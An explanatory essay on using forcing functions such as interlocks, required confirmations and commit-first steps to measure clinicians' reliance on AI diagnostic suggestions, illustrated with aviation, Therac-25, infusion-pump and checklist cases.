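# Forcing functions as tests of clinicians' reliance on AI diagnostic suggestions

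## What a forcing function is, and how it could test reliance

A forcing function is a design feature that prevents a person from proceeding until they have completed a step or some other condition is met. Engineers have built forcing functions into aircraft, medical devices and electronic ordering systems for decades, mainly to prevent errors. Designers can also add one to an artificial intelligence (AI) tool that suggests diagnoses, where it may also provide evidence of whether a clinician is judging the suggestions or merely accepting them.

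A doctor in an emergency department opens a patient's chest X-ray. An AI tool has marked a shadow in the right lung and suggests lung cancer. Before the suggestion can enter the patient's record, the doctor has to complete a step that depends on how the hospital has set up the software. The software may keep the "accept" button grey until the doctor has opened the full-size image. It may show a box with the words "I have reviewed this finding" until the doctor clicks on it. Or it may have withheld the suggestion until the doctor had typed in their own diagnosis.

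Scenes like this follow from a change in clinical work that AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes as a move from decision-maker to AI reviewer. Clinicians who used to reach a diagnosis from scratch now accept, reject or revise the software's diagnosis, which makes them the last check on its errors. AHRQ points out that this arrangement assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. One failure is overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice, as when the shadow is an old scar and the doctor records cancer. The other is underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Both depend on whether the tool was correct, so a high acceptance rate is not in itself a sign of overreliance, since a doctor who accepts every suggestion from a tool that is always right makes no errors.

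### Norman's account, and who does the checking

The cognitive psychologist Donald Norman did much to popularize the term in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988, later revised). He describes forcing functions as constraints under which "failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening". His first example is a car that will not start without its key. He then distinguishes interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts. An interlock makes operations happen in the proper order. For example, a microwave oven cuts its power when the door opens, and an automatic car will not leave Park until the driver presses the brake. A lock-in keeps an operation going, as when a program will not close until the user has dealt with unsaved work. A lockout keeps people away from a dangerous place or event. Some public buildings, for example, have a gate on the ground-floor stairs to stop people fleeing a fire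 from continuing down into the basement.

Norman classifies forcing functions by how they affect a sequence of actions, but for AI advice it is more useful to classify them by who does the checking.

An interlock, as the term is used here, is a mechanism by which the machine itself checks a condition and blocks the action if the condition fails. Because nobody has to remember anything, the *NCPS Patient Safety Intervention Hierarchy* puts interlocks among the stronger actions, and checklists and spoken readbacks among the intermediate ones. The hierarchy is a ranking of safety measures by strength from the National Center for Patient Safety (NCPS) of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. But a machine can check only what it has a standard for. Norman complains that hospital equipment will deliver a radiation dose a thousand times larger than normal. A simple "sensibility check" would stop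 that, because doses have a normal range. A diagnosis has no such range. Software that could reliably tell when the AI's diagnosis was wrong would be the better diagnostic tool, and the hospital would use it instead. So an interlock around an AI suggestion can establish that the doctor opened the image, or that the image belongs to this patient, but not that the shadow is a tumour.

A required confirmation leaves the checking to the person, who must state, click or re-enter something before the action goes ahead. Norman thinks such requests usually come at the wrong time, because people who have just asked for an action are certain they want it. How much a confirmation helps depends on the kind of error. In a slip, the person means to do one thing and does another. Norman's example is trying to type a capital W but hitting the wrong modifier key, which gives the command to close a window.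 The confirmation box is unexpected, so the person notices the slip. In a mistake, the intention itself is wrong. Someone who has decided to close a window and discard its contents expects the box and clicks without reading it, even if the wrong window is about to close. A doctor who accepts a false AI diagnosis because it looks convincing is making a mistake of this kind. A confirmation will catch a click on the wrong patient's row, particularly if the box shows the patient's name and the diagnosis in large type, but it is much less likely to catch the doctor's false belief.

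A commit-first step also relies on the clinician, who must record a diagnosis before the AI's suggestion appears. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most decision support gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. They name the two most prevalent causes of faulty diagnostic reasoning as anchoring (sticking to an initial impression despite later evidence) and premature closure (concluding before considering all the necessary evidence). A doctor who sees the AI's suggestion first can anchor on it. Committing first prevents this, but the doctor may instead anchor on their own written diagnosis and reject good advice.

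*A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction* (Wan and Bolton, 2021) gives a formal reason why order matters here. It defines A as the set of actions in the correct task and B as the set of actions in the error. If B contains an action that A does not, designers can lock out that action without affecting the correct task. If every action in B also belongs to A (B ⊆ A), a lockout is useless because it would block the correct task too. Designers can then only constrain the order or context of actions, which Wan and Bolton call an interlock. Accepting an AI diagnosis fits this case because the doctor accepts right and wrong suggestions with the same click, so designers can only control what has to come before it. By this reasoning, a commit-first step contains an interlock, but a minimal one. The software checks only that the diagnosis field is not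 empty, so the step's value depends on what the doctor enters.

Wan and Bolton recommend the least restrictive measure that works, because each constraint leaves people less free to improvise when something unforeseen happens. In an emergency department, for example, a patient may be deteriorating while a clinician has to type a diagnosis before continuing. They also count warning signs and training as "soft" forcing functions, a broader usage than Norman's, since neither physically stops anyone.

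### Stops in clinical software

Hospitals have long experience with forced steps in clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or suggestions about a particular patient. Alerts are usually divided into hard and soft stops. A hard stop blocks an order outright or lets it through only with a third party's approval. The literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a required call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist. A soft stop can be dismissed by the clinician alone, with or without giving a reason. Proceeding against an alert or a suggestion is called an override.

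Most soft stops are therefore required confirmations, and they have the weakness Norman describes. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention caused by many alerts of little use, makes this weakness worse.

AHRQ (2025) notes that these systems often ask people for a reason when they decline a recommendation. If a system asks nothing of those who accept, accepting is quicker, and the hospital collects reasons for overrides but none for agreement. Such a system would therefore record no reasons for overreliance, which consists of agreeing when one should not.

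### Croskerry's forcing strategies and the attempts to teach them

The idea reached diagnosis through emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, Pat Croskerry (2003) argued that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in the emergency department and are highly preventable. He proposed that clinicians use metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, to develop "cognitive forcing strategies" that would stop an error before it took effect.

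Some of these strategies are general questions that clinicians can ask themselves while weighing possible diagnoses. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* lists a few, including what the second most likely diagnosis is and which diagnosis they must not miss. Other strategies apply only to one situation, such as a rule that a rapid response team always orders the same heart tests and chest X-ray for a deteriorating adult with chest pain.

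Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, placed these strategies within a wider family of forcing functions that vary in strength. At the strong extreme, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody there can give one by accident. Explicit if-this-then-that rules are weaker, and simple encouragement is the mildest. Cognitive forcing strategies are a special case because clinicians have to internalise them and apply them deliberately. Unlike a microwave oven's interlock, a forcing strategy works only if the doctor remembers to use it, often when they feel surest of the answer.

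Four of the nine forcing functions in Croskerry and colleagues' table carry the note "No published examples". So does exposure control, which they class as a workplace measure and which limits what clinicians learn from others until they have formed their own impression. They report that some emergency physicians do not read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, and that clinicians can discourage patients from telling them what another doctor thought. A commit-first step applies the same idea to an AI tool, but software enforces the order and saves what the doctor wrote.

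Experiments on teaching forcing strategies have been discouraging. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of 191 final-year medical students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation at McMaster University in Canada. In the first week, 145 students took a 90-minute seminar on two biases: stopping the search after finding one diagnosis, and favouring a common diagnosis that comes easily to mind. They learned to monitor their own reasoning, name the bias and counter it, and then practised on cases. The other 46 were given the time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups worked through six test cases in their final examination.

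In the cases with two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the untrained students looked for the second one. In the cases where the uncommon diagnosis was correct, 45% of each group found it. Two further cases had only one diagnosis, to test whether training made students search too much. In those cases, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained students reported a second diagnosis that did not exist. None of these differences was statistically significant.

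The researchers did not randomise the students in this trial. They gave the seminar to the first eight rotation groups but not to the next three. With that sample, they could expect to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, so they may have missed a smaller benefit. Sherbino and colleagues also suggest that experts might gain more, because novices already reason slowly and analytically and so have little hasty intuition to correct. However, their earlier pilot study found no effect even when they tested students immediately after teaching them.

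The limited other evidence points the same way. BestBETs, which publishes short evidence summaries for emergency clinicians, searched for studies on teaching these strategies and found two relevant papers among 615, one of them the McMaster trial. The review *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016) concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small but consistent benefits. The review's corresponding author, Geoffrey Norman, also worked on the McMaster trial, so the two are not wholly independent.

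It is also unclear whether giving practising clinicians a debiasing tool while they work on a case does better. In a scoping review, Monash Health (2020), an Australian health service, reported that the most recent randomised trial tested such a tool in an online application and found no measurable effect on cognitive bias overall. A forcing strategy did seem to improve the quality of participants' reasoning in think-aloud interviews. The description fits a single-blind online trial by O'Sullivan and Schofield, reported in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*.

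These results are evidence against asking clinicians to notice their own biases. They are less direct evidence about cognitive forcing functions, which are steps placed at the moment of decision to make a person reason instead of accepting the first answer. One kind is a commit-first step, in which the doctor writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. This does not require the doctor to detect a bias or even to know that biases exist. The teaching trials cannot show whether it improves diagnosis.

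### Preventing an error and recording a judgement

A forced step can prevent an error, and it can also record what the clinician thought. Designers have mostly cared about prevention, and the best preventive devices often provide little information. For example, once a hospital has removed concentrated potassium from the ward, nobody can find out which nurses would have picked up the wrong vial. That missing information matters a good deal if the aim is to learn how carefully people check, rather than only to protect patients.

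A required confirmation records only that someone logged in as the doctor pressed a button at a certain time. The doctor may have studied the X-ray for two minutes beforehand or not looked at it at all. People also use such prompts in ways that designers did not foresee. Norman admits that he habitually quits programs without saving because he knows a warning will appear and offer to save for him. Since he clicks on that warning as part of a routine, the click is not evidence that he had second thoughts.

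A diagnosis that a doctor writes before seeing the AI's suggestion is more informative because it can be compared with the diagnosis the doctor gives afterward.

| First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | What a confirmation alone records | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Lung cancer | Accepted | The doctor already held this view |
| Pneumonia | Lung cancer | Accepted | The doctor switched to the AI's answer |
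| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Rejected | The doctor kept their own answer |
| Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Rejected | The doctor reconsidered and chose neither |

A confirmation alone doesn't distinguish the first two doctors, but only the second changed their answer after seeing the tool's, so only that case could be overreliance. It is overreliance if the patient has pneumonia, because the doctor gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. If the patient has cancer, the doctor took good advice. In ordinary practice the correct diagnosis may not be known for weeks, or ever, so researchers use planted errors, which are wrong suggestions inserted on purpose to see whether the user catches them.

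The comparison depends on how carefully the doctor makes the first entry. Norman describes a similar problem with the dead man's switch, a spring-loaded control that operators of trains and mowers must hold down so that the machine stops if they collapse. Some operators tied the control down or put a heavy weight on the pedal, so designers made switches that need medium pressure, repeated presses or answers to queries, which a weight could not provide. Requiring a typed diagnosis instead of a click is the same kind of change, but a hurried doctor can still type "chest problem" to get to the next screen. Doctors who have found the tool usually right are especially tempted to do this, because automation complacency, the reduced checking of a system with a good record, can set in before the suggestion appears.

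A forcing function's preventive effect also complicates its use as a test of reliance. A doctor who has to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion may look harder at the X-ray than one who does not. Hospitals want that effect, but it means the comparison measures reliance only among doctors who had to commit themselves first. The same doctors may rely on the tool more when they don't have to do so.

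## Interlocks in aircraft and medical devices

An interlock has four parts. A sensor reports a condition, logic compares the reading with a rule, a mechanism blocks the action while the reading breaks the rule, and a release allows the action once the reading meets the rule. The interlock on a Boeing 767's thrust reversers has all four. A thrust reverser slows an aircraft after landing by sliding back a sleeve on the engine's cover and turning part of the engine's airflow forwards. Using one in flight can be catastrophic.

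The *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* (1993), by Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee, describes the reverser's interlock switch by switch. The reverser runs on hydraulic pressure, which two valves control. An isolation valve lets pressure in, and a directional valve determines whether it holds the reverser shut or opens it. In normal use, three switches must close before the isolation valve opens. One closes when the landing gear, which hangs tilted in flight, is level, indicating that the aircraft is on the ground. Another closes when the pilot lifts the reverse lever by more than 10 degrees. The third stays closed unless the crew has operated the engine's fire switch. The directional valve has a similar set of three, except that the pilot must lift the lever by more than 29 degrees. Lifting the lever therefore opens the reverser after touchdown but not in flight, when the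 ground switches stay open.

Operating theatres have simpler interlocks. Many anaesthesia machines link the oxygen and nitrous oxide controls so that nobody can set a mixture with dangerously little oxygen. Medical gas hoses end in connectors that fit only the outlet for their own gas, so the connector's shape both detects a mismatch and prevents the connection. But the connector can't detect which gas is in the pipe, so if a builder has joined the wrong pipe to the outlet behind the wall, the hose will still fit and the patient will breathe the wrong gas.

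### Lauda Air 004: the interlock let a wrong action through

On 26 May 1991, a Lauda Air 767 bound for Vienna was climbing from Bangkok when its left thrust reverser opened at about 24,700 feet. The aircraft went out of control and broke up, killing all 223 people on board. Thai investigators found no sign that the crew had selected reverse thrust.

The likely weak point was a feature that Boeing had added to make the reversers more reliable. The FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, an account of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that reverser sleeves on the older 747 had sometimes crept backwards in flight until the airflow pulled them open. Boeing therefore gave the 767 an "auto-restow" circuit. If a sensor detected that a sleeve had moved, the circuit opened the isolation valve so that hydraulic pressure could push the sleeve back. This had to work in the air, so the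 circuit bypassed the ground signal. The rule for the isolation valve was in effect:

*open if (on the ground AND lever lifted AND fire switch normal) OR (sleeve out of place)*

During an auto-restow, only the directional valve kept the pressure on the closing side. Tests after the accident showed that a short circuit could switch that valve to "open" for up to a second, and that contamination inside it could have a similar effect. Inspections of other 767s found that about 40% of the reversers checked had badly adjusted auto-restow sensors, which could trigger the circuit unnecessarily. The design also relied on the two valves failing independently, but the FAA notes that their wires ran through the same bundles, so one damaged bundle could affect both.

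Nobody established which of these faults occurred, and the Thai committee concluded that it had not positively identified the specific cause. Fire had destroyed the flight data, and investigators received the directional valve nine months later, after someone outside the investigation had partly dismantled it.

About nine minutes before the reverser opened, the crew began discussing an amber light that warned of a fault in the isolation system. The co-pilot read from the handbook that "additional systems failures may cause in-flight deployment", but the handbook required no action. The captain called the light "just an advisory thing". In later simulations, Boeing's chief 767 test pilot could recover only by applying full opposite controls within four to six seconds.

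The handbook's calm tone reflected the industry's belief that an aircraft would stay controllable if a reverser opened in flight. More than 100 reversers had done so on earlier aircraft without a reported loss of control, and certification tests on the 767 had used low speeds and an idling engine. After the accident, Boeing separated the opening and closing functions and added a third lock, which it retrofitted to 2,100 aircraft, according to *The Lauda Air B767 Accident*.

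### Lufthansa 2904: the interlock blocked a right action

The opposite failure occurred in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official Polish report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, gives the conditions that the aircraft's braking devices needed to operate.

The reversers could open only when the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which required a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

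Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the pilots thought the whole aircraft had landed. They tried the wheel brakes and set the reverser levers to full, but the left wheels did not register contact until nine seconds after the right. By then the aircraft had travelled another 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway. The spoilers and reversers started working only after that, and the wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about four seconds longer. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

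The condition for deploying the spoilers was partly circular. The wings were still producing enough lift to keep weight off the left wheels, and the spoilers that would have removed that lift could not deploy until the wheels bore weight. The crew could not override the lockout.

According to the report transcribed by the University of Bielefeld, the main cause was the crew's decisions, not the interlock. The crew landed long and fast, with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, when they could still have abandoned the landing. The report adds that the aircraft's design limited their use of the brakes.

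In both accidents, the interlock relied on a proxy for the condition that mattered. Compressed shock absorbers usually mean that an aircraft has landed, but in one of the accidents the aircraft was on the runway for nine seconds before both compressed. Requiring more conditions makes an interlock less likely to open when it shouldn't, but more likely to stay shut when it should open. Suppose that each of three independent locks wrongly opens once in 100 flights. All three will wrongly open together only once in a million flights (0.01³). But if each also wrongly stays shut on one landing in 100, at least one will do so on about 3% of landings (1 − 0.99³). If the locks share wiring, they no longer fail independently, and much of the added protection against wrongly opening is lost.

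The two accident reports don't contain enough data to calculate the real values of these probabilities. They describe how an interlock failed, but not how often interlocks stopped a pilot's error or delayed the brakes on landing.

### The Therac-25: software in place of hardware

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' records.

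The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out and greatly weakened the X-rays. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path for each mode. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

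An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. It did not justify this figure and left programming errors out of the analysis.

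AECL had also weakened a check that depended on the operator. Operators set up parts of the machine by hand in the treatment room, then typed the treatment details at a console outside, and the software displayed "verified" if the details matched the settings. When operators complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the data by pressing the return key. A copied value always matches, so the check could no longer catch a wrong setting once it was copied.

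Faults often stopped the machine, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Some messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a "suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine, but after a "pause", the operator could press the P key, for "proceed", up to five times before the machine required a reset. One operator later testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions, and that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

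The first known victim, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical treatment is about 200 rads. She lost a breast and the use of an arm.

Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P repeatedly, with the same result, until the machine went into suspend. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November, but the overdose had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement had she lived.

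AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Canada's radiation regulator also wanted an independent interlock on the turntable, and it wanted dose-rate faults to end the treatment, which would have removed the option to press P. AECL reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three but did not install the interlock at that time.

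In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later wrote that because AECL had claimed an improvement, the staff had not suspected an overdose.

The fault became clear only after two accidents in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the other entries. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready". She started the beam, but the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading far below the prescribed dose. She pressed P to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up from the table when the beam came on again. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she could not see or hear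 him. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second. He died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the message, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. Once she entered a mode, the software began to set the magnets, which took about eight seconds. If she changed the mode during that time, one part of the program moved the turntable for the new mode while another kept the beam settings for the old one. The software did not check for this mismatch. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how quickly to type.

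The Therac-20 gives the best evidence of what the hardware missing from the Therac-25 would have done. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever new students started using it. He traced this to their unusual ways of editing the treatment data, which triggered the same software bug as in the Therac-25. An independent circuit stopped the Therac-20's beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. This was not an experiment, and the machines differed in other ways, but the same fault killed patients only where the hardware protection was missing.

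A sixth patient received an overdose in Yakima in January 1987, and AECL then added hardware safeguards. There were 11 machines and six known accidents, but the error rate is unknown because there is no count of total treatments or of the times operators pressed P harmlessly. Tyler alone had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

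### Infusion pumps: hard and soft limits

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, record what nurses do, so they provide evidence beyond accident histories. A "smart" pump contains a library of drugs with dose limits, and it compares the dose a nurse enters with the limits for the selected drug. A hard limit is an interlock because a nurse who enters a dose outside it has to enter a different dose or stop using the library. The nurse can override a soft limit by confirming the dose.

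Hard limits on infusion pumps do catch extreme entries. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026) counted 5,589 hard-limit blocks across 35,738 infusions at a hospital in Bogotá (*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*). The limit for the sedative midazolam was 15 milligrams an hour, and one attempted entry was 200. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, one attempted entry was 350 times the limit.

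*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of figures, covering 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for the pump manufacturer Baxter. Their third type of alert warns of a large change from the current rate.

| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions using the library | Average share that nurses overrode | Alerts counted as leading to reprogramming |
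|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override not possible | 289,650 |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 80,647 |
| Large rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 55,601 |

Hard limits produced the fewest alerts but 68% of what the researchers call "good catches". That share partly reflects their definition, which counts every hard-limit alert as a catch but counts other alerts only when the nurse changed the entry. A high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because many alerts concern doses that nurses are raising or lowering on purpose. Souza and colleagues could not tell which overrides were appropriate or whether the original entries would have harmed anyone.

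Nurses can also avoid the limits by running the pump in basic mode, without the drug library. They did so for about 4% of infusions in the Baxter data and 34% in Bogotá, where the hospital was in its first year with the monitoring system. The reason may be gaps in the library rather than haste. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that staff used basic mode for 11–16% of infusions and explained that the library lacked many of the fluids they were using.

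Estimates of how many errors the pumps prevent vary widely. A review, *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, cites one study with an 80% reduction in infusion-related drug errors, another with a 70% reduction in reported errors, and a two-year intensive care study in which the pumps reportedly prevented 1,136 errors. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a hospital-wide survey of infusions from ordinary pumps, in which Husch and colleagues found the wrong rate in 37 cases and the wrong drug in 14. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of the errors.

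Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. Pump records contain every entry outside the limits, including some that the nurse would have noticed anyway, while staff reports omit errors that nobody noticed. Husch and colleagues looked for all kinds of error, and a dose can be wrong for a particular patient but still within the limits. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a neonatal unit where only 21 of 601 reported medication errors (3.5%) involved a wrong infusion rate. Neither pump records nor error reports can replace a trial in which researchers randomly assign wards to pumps with or without limits and observe the errors directly.

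### Why a diagnosis is harder to check

Narváez-Martínez and colleagues list errors that a stand-alone smart pump cannot detect, including the wrong patient, the wrong drug and a change in the patient's condition. The pump can detect that 200 milligrams an hour is too much midazolam for almost anyone, but it cannot determine whether a particular patient needs midazolam, which is much closer to a diagnostic question.

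An interlock needs a condition that a machine can verify at the moment of the action. A sensor can measure a close proxy for whether an aircraft is on the ground, and pharmacists can agree on a maximum dose before a nurse programs the pump. A machine has no comparable standard for checking an AI's suggestion of lung cancer, because the biopsy or second scan that would confirm or rule out the cancer often comes weeks after the doctor's decision.

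Designers could use a substitute, as they do in aircraft, such as the AI tool's own confidence score. The software would block any suggestion that scored below a threshold. But the score comes from the same system as the diagnosis, so one error can affect both, much as the Therac-25's "verified" message came from the software that had mishandled the settings. A second AI model would be a better check if its errors were independent of the first model's. If both were trained on similar images, they might make the same mistake, just as two valves can fail together when their wires run in the same bundle. If the models disagreed, the software could determine only that at least one was wrong.

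Software can block a diagnosis that contradicts a recorded fact, such as appendicitis in a patient who has had their appendix removed, provided that the record is right. Like a hard limit on a pump, this check would miss errors that are plausible, such as an old scar misdiagnosed as a tumour.

A hospital can also put the interlock later in the patient's care. For example, its software could block an order for chemotherapy until the record contains a pathology report confirming cancer. This could protect the patient from the wrong treatment, but the doctor would have accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion well before then.

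## Checklists and spoken confirmations on the flight deck

Flaps and slats are movable panels on the back and front edges of a wing. Pilots extend them before takeoff so that the wing produces enough lift at low speed. In the 1980s, airliners such as the MD-82 had a warning for crews who forgot, but no interlock to prevent takeoff. Pilots relied mainly on a spoken checklist to avoid the mistake.

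Most airlines use challenge-and-response. One pilot reads an item from a card, such as "flaps". The other checks the flap lever and gauge and answers with the setting, such as "fifteen". The first pilot should also check before reading the next item. This is a required confirmation because airline rules require the answer, but the aircraft can take off without it.

In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1990) describe a checklist method they prefer to call "challenge-verification-response", which they say gives a crew two kinds of backup. First, the pilots set the controls from memory, in a fixed sweep across the panels called a flow, and then check them against the list. Second, two people look at each item. Some operators, including much of the military, instead use a "do-list", in which a pilot sets each control only when a colleague reads it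 out. This removes the second pass, so if an interruption makes the crew skip a line, they may never set that control.

### Why crews skip items or answer from memory

Degani and Wiener's field study covered 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, about 140 hours in all. The crews did not know exactly what the observers were looking for. The researchers also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They described behaviour but did not count it, so their work is better evidence of how checklists fail than of how often they fail.

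On some night flights, a pilot took the checklist card from its slot but left the light off, so nobody could have read it. Other pilots reached out, touched the card and recited the items from memory. Pilots often answered the moment they heard an item, especially during a busy approach, and some readers kept their eyes on the card instead of checking their colleague. Some crews read several items together and answered them in a batch. A few pilots gave all the answers first and then looked at the controls to see whether the answers were true. Degani and Wiener suspect these pilots sensed how poor the official check had become. But their own check depended on having a spare moment afterwards.

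Much of this comes from repetition. A short-haul pilot may run the checklists three to ten times a day, and the controls are nearly always set correctly already. Many of the pilots interviewed admitted they had at some time looked at a wrongly set control and seen it as correct. Nearly all agreed that the checklist often became an automatic routine, which some called a "sing-song". Crews also get little evidence that the checklist is useful, because it rarely finds an error. Degani and Wiener compare this to wearing a seat belt for years without a crash.

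Long checklists make matters worse. One airline's DC-9 crews had 81 items to complete between starting the engines and taking off. Managers tend to add an item after each mishap, and Degani and Wiener complain that the checklist becomes a "dumping site" for problems that belong elsewhere. Of two airlines flying the Boeing 757, one had 50 items and the other had 13 for the same phase on the ground.

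Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that an operator omits about one item in 100 from a list with no way to tick items off, and about three in 1,000 from a list with one. At those rates, if omissions were independent, a crew using a 50-item list with no way to tick items off would miss at least one item on about 39% of flights (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Shortening the list to 13 items would reduce that to 12%, while keeping all 50 and adding a way to tick them off would reduce it to about 14%. The rates may differ in cockpits, where most omissions are harmless because the pilots have already set the control.

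A short checklist can tempt crews to skip it. Degani watched six 757 crews, and two of them left out the in-flight checklists on one leg of their trip. The airline's list was short enough to memorise, and these were brief flights at the end of the day. In both cases the captain was responsible for reading the list, and the first officer did not comment.

Interruptions are another cause. A paper card has no marker for the last item done, so after a radio call the pilots must remember where they stopped. Some keep a thumb on the current line. Crews also have to remember to start the checklist, and many rely on a familiar event to prompt them, such as reaching the edge of the runway. If they are busy when that happens, nothing else may remind them.

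### Northwest 255: nobody asked the question

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. The MD-82 struck a light pole beyond the runway and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which would have prompted them to check the flaps.

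The crew had done the first checklist before starting the engines. As they began to taxi, they learned that the airport had switched runways and that they would use the shortest of the three. The first officer tuned one radio to the new airport information and then looked up whether the aircraft was light enough for that runway. It was about 1,000 pounds under the limit at the higher of the two temperatures in the chart. Meanwhile, the captain missed a turn, and the first officer had not changed to the radio frequency the controller had given him. He had to contact the controller again for a new route.

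Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished the taxi checklist within a minute or two of starting to taxi. Degani and Wiener quote the NTSB's view that by the time the distractions had ended, the aircraft had passed the places that normally reminded crews to start it. As another safeguard, company rules required the captain to call for each checklist by name and the first officer to ask if he did not. After the engines started, the captain called for none of the remaining checklists and the first officer did not prompt him. In *Northwest 255 at DTW*, Lauber (1989), a member of the NTSB, saw little sign of challenge and response in the record of the flight.

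The aircraft also had an automatic takeoff warning. According to the FAA's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, N312RC*, its rule for the flaps and slats was in effect:

*warn if (on the ground) AND (either throttle at least 33% forward) AND (lever does not match the planned flap setting)*

The crew had entered the planned setting of 11 degrees into a cockpit computer but left the lever at "up", so all three conditions were true as the takeoff began. The voice recorder picked up no warning. Investigators recovered the warning unit almost undamaged, and it worked when they installed it in another aircraft. They concluded that an interruption at a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat had cut off its power.

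The NTSB considered three explanations for why the breaker was not carrying current. Someone might have opened it deliberately, perhaps to silence nuisance warnings. An overload might have tripped it without the crew noticing. Or it might have looked closed while dirt or a film on its contacts blocked the current. Tests on 19 similar breakers showed that this could happen. The recorder had captured no nuisance warnings in the previous 30 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had touched the breaker. But it could not rule out a deliberate act, and it left the cause undetermined.

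Two other Northwest first officers who had watched the aircraft from nearby recalled that its flaps were extended. One said this "is normal" but could not say how far they were extended. The physical evidence contradicted both accounts. The first officers may have remembered what they were used to seeing, much like the pilots who told Degani and Wiener that they had misread a control.

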